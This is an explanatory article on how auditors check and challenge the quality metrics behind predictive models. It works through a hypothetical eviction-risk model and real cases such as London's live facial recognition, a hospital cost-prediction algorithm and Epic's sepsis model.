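# Does the quality metric fit the use? How auditors judge a developer's definition of model quality

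## What is a definition of model quality, and what does an auditor do with it?

A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Banks use these models to predict which borrowers will default, hospitals use them to predict which patients will get worse, and employers use them to rank applicants. Before putting a model to use, developers normally test it on cases whose answers they already know, calculate a score from the results, and compare it with a pass mark.

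A model's *quality definition* is the set of decisions about which number to calculate, on which cases, and how high is high enough. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (2026), a study of motion-capture software, describes an AI audit as a comparison between how a system behaves and how it should behave. The quality definition is the developer's statement of what the model should do. An auditor can check whether the model meets this definition and whether the definition suits the place where people will use the model.

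### A bundle of choices

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) compares the question "is this a good model?" with "is this a good glass?" A glass for a toddler should not break, while a glass for serving wine to one's boss should impress. Nobody can answer either question without knowing the purpose. For a model, that means knowing the *deployment context*, which is the people, data, workflow and decisions among which the model will operate, and the consequences of its errors.

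A hypothetical city housing office wants to reach tenants before they lose their homes. It commissions a model to score every household in its files, and caseworkers will phone those with high scores.

No database records which tenants are about to lose their homes, so the developers train the model to predict eviction filings in court within the following twelve months. The filing is the *label*, the recorded outcome they use to train and score the model. It is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the office cares about. Tenants who move out after a threatening letter, before any filing, don't appear in the court records, so a model could predict filings very well and still miss all of them.

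They also need a test population. Last year's public-housing tenants are the easiest to get, but a good result on them may not carry over if the office later calls private tenants. The model outputs a score, so someone has to set a *threshold* above which a household goes on the call list. Someone also picks the *metric*, the formula that turns results on test cases into a number. Weights determine how much a missed household counts relative to a wasted call. A team that never discusses weights still uses them, since even plain accuracy gives every error the same weight. The comparator is what the model has to beat, perhaps the caseworkers' current list or a simple rule such as two months of unpaid rent. The pass mark is the value the model must reach on the metric, say 85 percent.

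Any one of these choices can be wrong for the use even if the others are fine. A sensible metric is little help if the developers calculated it on the wrong tenants, or if the threshold puts more names on the list than anyone can call.

### The basic metrics, on 10,000 cases

Suppose the developers test the model on 10,000 households, 100 of which later received an eviction filing. The *base rate*, the share of cases that have the outcome, is 1 percent. At the chosen threshold, the model flags 90 of those 100 households and also flags 5 percent of the other 9,900.

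| | Model flags the household | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing followed | 90 (true positives, TP) | 10 (misses, or false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| No filing followed | 495 (false alarms, or false positives, FP) | 9,405 (correct negatives, TN) | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Four standard metrics come out of these cells. *Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the model got right:

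$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN} = \frac{9{,}495}{10{,}000} = 94.95\%$$

*Sensitivity*, which many developers call recall, is the share of true cases that the model flags:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{90}{100} = 90\%$$

The *false positive rate* is the share of cases without the outcome that the model flags all the same:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{495}{9{,}900} = 5\%$$

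*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true cases:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{90}{585} \approx 15.4\%$$

A developer could truthfully report 94.95 percent accuracy, yet about 85 of every 100 calls a caseworker made from the list would go to households that were not heading for a filing. Accuracy is an especially poor guide here because a model that flagged nobody would be right about 9,900 households and score 99 percent. Google uses the same 1 percent case in its guidance for developers and advises against using accuracy wherever one class is rare.

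All four figures depend on the threshold. Raising it tends to reduce false alarms and increase misses, and lowering it does the reverse, so precision and sensitivity usually move in opposite directions. Google recommends tracking sensitivity when a miss is the worse error, and the false positive rate when a false alarm is worse.

Combining metrics into one score does not remove the choice. The popular F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, is 0.26 for the housing model. A model in another city, where 585 of 10,000 households received filings, could find 90 of them, miss 495 and raise 10 false alarms. Its accuracy would also be 94.95 percent and its F1 0.26, because swapping the numbers of false positives and false negatives changes neither score, as Hutchinson and colleagues point out. But the second city's office would have a short, reliable call list, and hundreds of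 families would get no call.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) treats F1's failure to count correct negatives as an important flaw. It recommends focusing on discrimination (whether cases with the outcome get higher scores than cases without it), calibration (whether, for example, the outcome occurs in about 20 percent of cases given a 20 percent risk) and utility (whether decisions turn out better on average with the model).

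### Why developers and decision owners can want different things

Machine-learning researchers often evaluate a model to learn about the method that produced it. Hutchinson and colleagues call this learner-centric evaluation, as opposed to application-centric evaluation, which tries to predict what will happen when the model is used in a particular setting. They read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision and found that test data commonly came from the same distribution as the training data, most papers gave single figures without error bars, and the most frequent metrics did little to distinguish one kind of error from another. These practices are defensible for comparing two algorithms, but become a problem when a team building the housing model adopts them.

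There is also an organisational reason. Britain's National Audit Office, which wrote a white paper on auditing machine learning with its counterparts in Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany, warns that developers often concentrate on optimising particular numeric metrics and so neglect compliance, transparency and fairness. The people who own the model within the decision process are almost always different people, as in the housing office, where the developers answer for the score and the manager has to staff the telephones. These owners may not tell the developers what they need, so even when everyone acts in good faith, the model can raise costs and slow routine work.

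The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal agencies, warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. To reduce that risk, it recommends starting development with a clear statement of purpose and considering the views of the model's users. The guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI.

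### Who audits, and for whom

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. They use "independent" to mean operationally separate from the team that built the system, so a colleague from another department can qualify. The *auditee* is the developer, agency or buyer whose model or evaluation the auditor examines.

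Internal reviewers work inside the organisation and report to its management. They can potentially see all the code, data and discarded experiments, and talk to the people who made the choices. In a large bank, one group typically validates the models, and internal audit then examines whether that validation was rigorous, generally without repeating it. Internal reviewers have less access when the model comes from a vendor, who may withhold the code and data. Management's interests also limit what they look for. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give the example of policing software, whose makers naturally put their police customers' needs first, although neighbourhood residents may expect something else from it.

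*Supreme audit institutions* are states' independent auditors of public bodies, such as the US Government Accountability Office or the Netherlands Court of Audit. They normally have legal access to government records and report to the legislature. Much of their AI work so far is about administration rather than individual models. For example, Israel's audit office coordinated an audit by 12 such institutions of how prepared governments were for AI (SAI Israel, 2026). Regional and city auditors do related work. The law firm briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) reports that New York's state comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools and found that enforcement "ineffective".

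That hiring law also created work for paid assurance firms, because it requires an independent bias audit of each tool. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on its authors' experience of performing these audits, describes two methods. In a direct assessment, the firm tests the model itself. In an indirect verification, the auditee does the testing and the firm examines the evidence, which is cheaper on a large scale but offers less protection against rubber-stamping. In both cases, the client often chooses and pays the auditor. The paper accepts this payment if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest, and classifies such an audit as external, whereas Birhane and colleagues classify any contracted auditor as internal. Who paid and who set the criteria matter more than the label, so a reader of an audit report should find out both.

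Regulators act for the public and can back their findings with legal orders. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, brought a complaint against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate. Independent testing measured 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose writing. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic text, while marketing it for ordinary online content. Under the final order, Workado may make such claims only with competent and reliable evidence. A 2024 settlement in Texas dealt directly with definitions. Pieces, a healthcare AI company, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where hallucinations are false or misleading outputs. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) reports that Pieces denied any violation but must now disclose the meaning of any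 metric it uses to advertise accuracy.

Outside researchers, journalists and campaign groups have no contract and usually no privileged access. They choose their own targets, on behalf of the people they think the system affects, and they risk retaliation from the company. Raji and colleagues note that this work is not conventionally considered auditing. Birhane and colleagues, who include Raji, use a broader definition that covers it, and found 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022. The broader definition seems more useful because outsiders can ask what an official test left out. NIST, the US standards institute, had tested facial recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began to measure them only after an outside audit called Gender Shades. Raji and colleagues write that some groups then turned out to be up to 100 times more likely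 than white men to be misidentified.

### Verification and challenge

The NIST tests may have contained no arithmetical errors throughout those years, but they lacked a breakdown by group, and recalculating the overall figures would not have supplied one. An auditor therefore has two tasks. *Verification* is checking that the reported figure follows from the stated definition and the data. *Challenge* is asking whether the stated definition is right for the deployment context.

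Suppose the quality definition for the housing office's model requires a sensitivity of at least 85 percent for eviction filings within twelve months, measured on last year's 10,000 households. The developers report 90 percent. The auditor obtains the records, scores and threshold, repeats the calculation, and finds that the model flagged 90 of the 100 households with filings, which confirms the reported figure.

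The auditor then asks how the office will use the list, which has 585 names in no particular order. The caseworkers can make 150 calls before it goes out of date. At a precision of 15.4 percent, those calls will reach about 23 of the 100 households that need one. The definition fails the challenge because it doesn't cover false alarms or staffing, so the model could pass with 90 percent sensitivity while the office missed roughly three quarters of the families it meant to help. A ranked list might do much better, but the auditor cannot tell how much from the sensitivity at one threshold. If the office instead mailed every flagged household a leaflet about legal aid, the 495 unnecessary letters would cost little, and the same definition would be quite reasonable.

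Researchers disagree about how far an auditor may challenge a developer's definition of quality. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* favours fixed, public criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion on each point. Such audits are easier to compare and repeat, but an auditor who works strictly to the criteria has no occasion to object to them, so any challenge must come earlier, when someone writes the criteria. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors of the most capable AI systems to be able to set metrics and criteria themselves, not just validate the company's choices. That catches a badly chosen metric, but it relies more on the auditor's judgement and requires deeper access to the company.

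Bank supervisors expect a challenger to have more than the right to object. The Federal Reserve wrote in 2011 that "effective challenge" depends on incentives, competence and influence. Under its 2026 guidance, a challenger still needs expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get something changed. Standing matters because a dispute over what to measure is usually harder to settle than a dispute over a calculation. If an auditor reruns the test and gets 80 percent instead of 90, the two sides can go through the records until they find the mistake. But if the auditor objects that the 90 percent measures the wrong thing, the auditee can reply that the auditor has misunderstood the job. This happened when New York City's comptroller audited the police department's use of ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts officers to gunfire.

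## How can a correctly calculated score approve a model that fails in use?

Both sides in such a dispute may have calculated correctly. A metric may ignore how common the outcome is where people will use the model, what threshold they will set, how each error will affect them, and which groups the errors will fall on. Its value also depends on which denominator the developers use. The housing office's model, which has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, illustrates most of these problems.

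### Base rate

A random sample of 1,000 households from the city would contain only about ten with eviction filings, too few to measure sensitivity well. The developers might sensibly build a balanced test set instead, with 1,000 households that have filings and 1,000 that don't. The model would flag 900 of the households with filings and 50 of the others, so its precision would be 900 out of 950, or 94.7 percent. In the city, where 1 percent of households have filings, the same model has a precision of 15.4 percent.

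Writing π for the base rate, the general formula is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

A flag multiplies the odds of a filing by 18, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate (90/5). In the balanced set, this raises the odds from 1:1 to 18:1. In the city, it raises them from 1:99 to 18:99, which is still less than one in five.

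| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per correct flag | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 0.06 | 92.5% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 0.5 | 94.5% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 5.5 | 94.95% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 55.5 | 94.995% |

Accuracy rises while precision falls sharply. The model correctly classifies 95 percent of households without filings but only 90 percent of those with filings, so its accuracy is higher where filings are rarer. A team that tracked only accuracy would think the model had improved between the test set and the city. To reach even 50 percent precision in the city, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent without losing any sensitivity.

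All this assumes that sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same outside the test, but they may not. If the developers took their 1,000 filing-free households from tenants who had never paid late, the 5 percent false positive rate would be too low for tenants who fall behind and then catch up. So besides correcting precision for the base rate, an auditor has to find out how the developers picked the test cases.

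### Threshold

Developers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

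The area is also the average sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0 to 100 percent, with equal weight on each. The housing office can make 150 calls, and a false positive rate of about 1.5 percent would fill all of them with false alarms. More than 98 percent of the range therefore corresponds to thresholds the office could never use.

Suppose two models each sort the 10,000 households into an upper and a lower group, and order the households at random within each group.

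| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Upper group | 150 households, 51 with filings | 4,950 households, 99 with filings |
| Lower group | 9,850 households, 49 with filings | 5,050 households, 1 with a filing |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Filings reached with 150 calls | 51 | 3 on average |
| Filings reached with 4,950 letters | about 75 on average | 99 |

For a model with only two groups, the AUC is the average of two numbers, the percentage of true cases that fall in the upper group and the percentage of other cases that fall in the lower group. These are 51 and 99 percent for model A and 99 and 51 percent for model B, so their AUCs are equal. With 150 calls, model A is 17 times as useful as model B, which is barely better than choosing people at random. If the office sends letters instead, model B is better.

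Hutchinson and colleagues ask whether threshold-free metrics like AUC remove too much of the deployment context, and recommend reporting precision and recall together at a range of thresholds. They still see some use for AUC, since it measures how well a model ranks cases and can help compare learning algorithms. But the housing office needs to know how well the model performs at the top of the list.

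### Error costs

Once the office has picked a threshold, it still has to decide how many wasted calls it would accept to avoid missing one family. Suppose it hires more staff and can now call everyone the model flags. A rival model flags only 80 households, of which 40 are false alarms, and misses 60 families. The rival still scores higher than the original model on both accuracy (99.0 percent against 94.95) and F1 (0.44 against 0.26).

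If one miss is as bad as *w* wasted calls, the original model's errors are equivalent to 10*w* + 495 wasted calls and the rival's to 60*w* + 40. The original is better whenever *w* is above 9.1. An office that thinks a missed family is worse than ten wasted calls, which seems a fairly modest view, should reject the rival, even though it scores better on both metrics.

Accuracy sets *w* at 1. F1 also implies a value for *w*, but that value is harder to see and isn't fixed. Within one city, finding a missed household removes a miss and adds a true positive, and both changes raise F1. For small changes, finding one more true case raises F1 as much as removing (2/F1 − 1) false alarms, which is 6.6 for the original model, 3.5 for the rival, and close to 1 for a nearly perfect model. The implied weight on missing a family therefore falls as F1 rises, although the consequences for the family are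 the same.

Hutchinson and colleagues describe the F-score as a peculiar average of unlike quantities that is difficult to interpret if the goal is to maximise a model's usefulness. They advise weighting the harms of false alarms and missed cases appropriately if people can compare them, and reporting the two errors separately if not. Net benefit is one way to state the chosen weight, because it multiplies false alarms by that weight before subtracting them from true positives.

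### Averaging

The office's quality definition requires a sensitivity of at least 85 percent, and the original model passes with 90. Suppose 20 of the 100 households with filings live in one outlying district. The model could reach 90 percent by finding 78 of the 80 elsewhere and 12 of the 20 in the district, where it would miss 40 percent of the households with filings. If the office later made the district its priority, sensitivity for its calls would drop to 60 percent without any change to the model.

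A breakdown by group or site would reveal this, although results for small groups are noisy. Finding 12 of 20 is compatible with a true sensitivity of anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. Even the top of that range is below the pass mark here, so the auditor would have good grounds to object. With only five filings in the district, the auditor could conclude little either way and might ask for more cases from there before accepting the overall figure.

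### Denominator: live facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and alerts officers when a face is similar enough to an image on the list. Dividing the number of false alerts by the number of faces scanned can give a very different result from dividing it by the total number of alerts, because almost no one who walks past is on the list.

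For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six of ten test deployments by the Metropolitan Police, between June 2018 and February 2019. They sat in the control rooms and followed what happened after each alert. They analysed 42 alerts, after excluding a few that came before street teams were in place or repeated an earlier match. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the people flagged in the other 26. Four disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the system had been right 8 times and wrong 14 times.

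| What the figure counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches among people stopped | 14 of 22 | 63.6% |
| Alerts without a verified correct match | 34 of 42 | 81.0% |
| Alerts that officers rejected | 16 of 42 | 38.1% |
| The police force's error rate per face | errors divided by all faces scanned | 0.1% |

*MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) gives the force's figure and reports its reaction to the study. The force had declined to respond to a draft. After publication, Duncan Ball, a senior officer in the force, criticised the study's tone as "negative and unbalanced" and insisted that the deployments had succeeded in identifying wanted offenders.

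The evidence doesn't fully support the headline in Thompson's article. Nobody checked the identities of 20 of the 42 people, and Fussey and Murray warn that "verifiably correct" doesn't mean "correct". The share of false alerts was between 33 percent, if all 20 unchecked alerts were correct, and 81 percent, if all 20 were false. The true figure is probably nearer 81 percent, since officers rejected 16 of the 20 after comparing the images. But the officers' judgement was poor too, since 14 of the 22 people they stopped as credible matches were the wrong people. The study doesn't settle which way of counting false positives is right.

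I think both denominators have a proper use.

A pedestrian who wants to know the risk of a false alert needs the error rate per face scanned, while an officer about to stop someone needs the rate per alert. The rate per face cannot show whether the system finds anyone, because it leaves out correct alerts. Big Brother Watch (2023), a group that campaigns against facial recognition, cites a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020. The cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one correct one, an error rate of 0.081 percent per face and 87.5 percent per alert.

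Campaigners' totals also need checking. The deployments that the group lists from 2016 to May 2023 add up to 150 false alerts and 27 correct ones, so about 85 percent of the alerts were false. But 95 of the false alerts came from the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, when the police were using an older algorithm. Without that event the share falls to 68 percent, which is still high but describes the later system better.

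The force's results have since improved greatly. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent. In November 2026 the force's website still listed no later annual report. Its statement *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives 12 false alerts "last year", also from more than three million faces. South West Londoner, a local news site, reports that deployment records show the share of alerts that were false falling from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. The 2020 figure rests on just the eight alerts at Oxford Circus, but the old objection no longer applies to the force's current results, because very few of its alerts now name the wrong person.

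The rate of false alerts per face is still a poor pass mark, as a trial at London railway stations shows. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police, a separate force, had scanned over 330,000 faces by June, with one false alert and no correct ones. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, with still only one false alert and no arrests directly from the technology. One error in 500,000 faces is 0.0002 percent, marginally better than the Metropolitan Police's rate. Yet SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police made 173 arrests in a Croydon pilot in which some 470,000 people passed its cameras. The sites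 and watchlists may explain the difference, but a pass mark based on false alerts per face would have approved both deployments.

Neither denominator counts misses, meaning people on the watchlist who walk past without an alert. If the police raised the similarity threshold, the published false alert rate would probably improve, but it would not show the extra misses. Fussey and Murray describe how, during the early trials, the police loaded a second list with images of officers and technical staff to monitor the system. Testers can count misses with such a list because they know who walked past. The force also cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which found the system accurate and balanced across ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses.

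An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were, and everyone had the same risk of a false alert, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. If a quarter were, it would occur about 0.04 percent of the time. To judge the force's reply, an auditor would need the make-up of the crowds at the chosen sites, which the overall rate of 0.0003 percent does not show.

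### The assumptions behind a single accuracy figure

Hutchinson and colleagues surveyed 200 research papers. Half came from the main computational linguistics conference between 2017 and 2021, and the rest came from a leading computer vision conference between 2019 and 2021 and a medical imaging conference in 2021. The team divided the papers among themselves and recorded each paper's metrics, the source of its test data and any statistical analysis.

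Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, 76 used accuracy or a closely related metric, 74 used F-scores or the similar overlap measures common in image work, and 44 used AUC or a related area metric. In 175 papers, at least some test data came from the same distribution as the training data, and 53 used data from a different one. Only 31 reported statistical significance, and 26 gave error bars or another measure of variation. Breakdowns by group were rare, and no paper included a fairness analysis.

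These counts cover research papers from before ChatGPT, so they can't establish how companies test their products today. The survey also didn't track any models after they were put into use. Its more lasting contribution is to identify six assumptions someone has to make to answer the question "how will this model affect the place where people use it?" with a single accuracy figure. The table below applies these assumptions to the housing office.

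| Assumption | What it can hide | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism: only the model's direct consequences matter | How developers obtained the data, and duties to the people affected | Tenants never agreed to this use of their rent records |
| Abstractability from context: inputs, predictions and recorded answers can stand in for the whole setting | Feedback loops and the people who act on the output | A call prevents a filing, so next year's data record a false alarm |
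| Input myopia: evaluators can ignore the inputs once the model has made its prediction | Failures concentrated in one group or kind of case | The model misses 40 percent of families in one district |
| Quantifiability: one number can express each person's benefit or harm, and evaluators can average these numbers | Harms that people cannot sensibly compare | A family's homelessness and a tenant's embarrassment go on one scale |
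| Equivalent failures: all errors are equally bad | Rare but severe errors | A missed family counts the same as a wasted call |
| Test data validity: test results carry over to use | Changes in the population and unrepresentative samples | A balanced test set makes the call list look far more precise |

The assumptions build on one another, but a team can drop one while keeping the rest. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that some robustness tests check for changes in the data but still make the other five assumptions. Some fairness tests compare recall or precision between groups, which takes the inputs into account and separates the types of error, but still assume that the test data are representative. An auditor can use the list to see what an apparently thorough evaluation has skipped.

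The assumption about context is the hardest to fix by changing the formula. In the London trials, an alert led to a stop only after officers had judged the match, so the software's error rate did not measure how often the police would stop the wrong person. In the housing office, a successful call prevents the filing that would have confirmed the model's prediction, so the model may look worse as the calls become more effective. The office would need to compare the households it called with similar ones it did not.

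### The case for common metrics

Simple, widely used metrics make models easier to compare. A city choosing between five vendors would have difficulty comparing them if each defined quality differently. AUC has the further advantage that a change in the base rate alone does not affect it, whereas such a change lowered the housing model's precision from 94.7 to 15.4 percent.

Common metrics also make cherry-picking harder. If a developer tries 20 independent measures, each with a 5 percent chance of showing an improvement that isn't there, the chance of at least one false success is 64 percent. In the London trials, the available figures varied widely even without such a search. The same few dozen alerts supported figures of 38, 64 and 81 percent, and the police preferred a figure of 0.1 percent. Developers who are allowed to tailor the metric to the use may instead choose one that makes the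 result look good.

But most of this protection comes from fixing the metric in advance, which a team can do just as well with a metric designed for the housing office as with F1. Before seeing any results, it could commit to counting the families reached in 150 calls. Even with a familiar metric, a developer can choose a flattering test set or threshold. Vendors can be compared fairly only if they all test on the same cases, and even then the two models with an AUC of 0.75 would have tied.

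The defence therefore justifies reporting common metrics, but not relying on them alone to approve a model for a particular use. A practical compromise is to publish them with the counts of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives at the intended threshold, broken down by group where the groups are large enough. The housing office could then work out precision at its own base rate and decide how heavily to weigh each missed family, provided that eviction filings were the right outcome to count.

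## Does the score measure the outcome that matters?

Eviction filings don't include tenants who leave before their landlord goes to court. Suppose a follow-up survey of the 10,000 households finds that 150 lost their homes during the year, 60 after a filing and 90 without one. The model flags 90 percent of the 60. If it flags only 5 percent of the 90, its usual rate for households without filings, it flags about 59 of the 150, so its sensitivity is 39 percent for lost homes but still 90 percent for filings.

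A different formula would not help, because accuracy, F1, AUC and any weighting of the errors all use the court record as the right answer. Tenants who leave before a filing probably resemble those who face one, so the real figure might be well above 39 percent. But the office can find out only by collecting data on lost homes.

### From a concept to a decision

*Construct validity* is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended attribute. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to psychologists of the 1950s, who needed it for attributes that no single criterion could define. Validity theorists now apply the term to how people interpret and use a score, not to the test itself. The eviction model's score might therefore be valid for forecasting the court's workload but not for finding families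 who need help.

The theorist Samuel Messick named two main threats to a test's validity. A test can leave out part of what it should measure, as the court records leave out the 90 households. A score can also depend on something irrelevant. If some landlords file after one missed payment and others wait for months, the model will partly learn to recognise landlords.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level framework from the social sciences. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a phrase such as "at risk of losing a home". The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, such as "leaves the home involuntarily within twelve months". The *measurement instrument* is the procedure that produces the data, such as a search of court records by address, and the *measurements* are the resulting labels. Their paper is about generative AI,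 but they note that the framework also suits other machine-learning systems.

Developers often go from the background concept straight to the instrument without writing down a definition. Tenants and caseworkers then have nothing to dispute unless they can read the code, and an auditor can't easily tell a bad definition from a bad database search. Language-model benchmarks have the same weakness. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, nearly half of which came with no evidence or argument for construct validity.

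Peh and colleagues also describe Michael Kane's view that validation is an argument with four inferences. The argument goes from a performance to a score, from the score to similar tasks, from those tasks to the real setting, and from there to a decision. An auditor can question each step in both schemes.

| Step | Question for the auditor | A worrying answer at the housing office |
|---|---|---|
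| Background concept to definition | What exactly does the team mean by the outcome, and who would disagree? | "At risk" means a court filing, because the database has filings |
| Definition to instrument | Do the records capture everything in the definition, and nothing else? | The search misses informal evictions and counts filings that landlords withdrew |
| Instrument to measurements | Whose records did the team collect, and from when? | Only public-housing tenants, last year |
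| Scoring | Did everyone apply the same rules to the same kind of case? | Two clerks code withdrawn filings differently |
| Generalisation | Would another sample of similar cases give a similar result? | The district figure rests on 20 filings |
| Extrapolation | Does success on the label mean success on the real outcome? | The model finds 90 percent of filings but 39 percent of lost homes |
| Decision | Does acting on a high score help? | The call comes after the family has packed |

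Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. Two clerks might agree about every court record and still be coding the wrong event. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, makes the same point about tests of AI agents, where raters can agree perfectly about a distorted input. Proxies tend to fail when they are extrapolated, and the failure is hard to see if nobody records the real outcome.

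### Health costs in place of health needs

A commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for care management failed in this way. Care management gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores, diagnoses, test results and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used past claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost over the next year. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered whether to enrol others above the 55th.

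The algorithm did well at predicting its label, which was cost. Black and White patients with equal scores went on to have about the same costs. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs for each race would have found nothing wrong.

When the researchers compared health instead, Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26 percent. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker. The gap arose because Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers linked the lower costs to poorer access to care and to differences in how doctors treated Black patients.

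Simple arithmetic shows how a gap in spending becomes a gap in health. Suppose the score tracks spending, and spending equals need *n* multiplied by the amount *a* that the health system spends per unit of need. For two groups with the same score:

$$n_1 a_1 = n_2 a_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{n_1}{n_2} = \frac{a_2}{a_1}$$

If the system spends 80 cents on one group for every dollar it spends on equally ill people in another, members of the first group have to be 25 percent sicker to get the same score. More data or a better learning method would only make the algorithm reproduce that difference more accurately.

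Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those who scored above the 97th percentile. The researchers simulated swapping the healthiest White patients above this threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold, which raised the share to 46.5 percent. This widely quoted figure comes from the simulation, not from changing the label. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top 3 percent with total cost as the label and 26.7 percent with the number of active chronic conditions. The better label nearly doubled the share, but the effect was much smaller than in the simulation. Chronic conditions are also a proxy, since they only appear in the records once a doctor has diagnosed them.

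The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The developer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. Optum, which journalists identified as the developer, said publicly that the cost model was only one of many things to consider when choosing patients, and that the doctor's expertise mattered most.

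That reply is partly right, because predicted cost is a good label for a hospital forecasting its budget. But this hospital used the score to assign places automatically, and the study found that doctors' enrolment decisions corrected only a small part of the gap.

### Predicting sepsis or predicting its treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, built a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

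Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a researcher at the university, objected that hospitals bill inconsistently and that clinicians miss cases. Epic's labels therefore recorded when clinicians noticed sepsis and left out the cases they missed.

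Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan. They replaced Epic's sepsis label with a definition that combined public-health surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. Under this definition, 2,552 hospitalisations (7 percent) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. It raised an alert in 18 percent of hospitalisations but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. Singh attributed the disagreement with Epic to definitions, not a miscalculation: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis."

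Epic's spokesperson told TechTarget that the study had left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model, and that the researchers had chosen a threshold that "casts a wide net". MedCity News (2021) reports that Epic also cited work at the University of Colorado Health, where the model had been more accurate than the existing warning score.

A low threshold can explain many of the false alarms but not the AUC, which covers every threshold. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Michigan's alert threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The Colorado result is relevant to a hospital choosing between two warning systems, but it does not show that either gives useful warnings.

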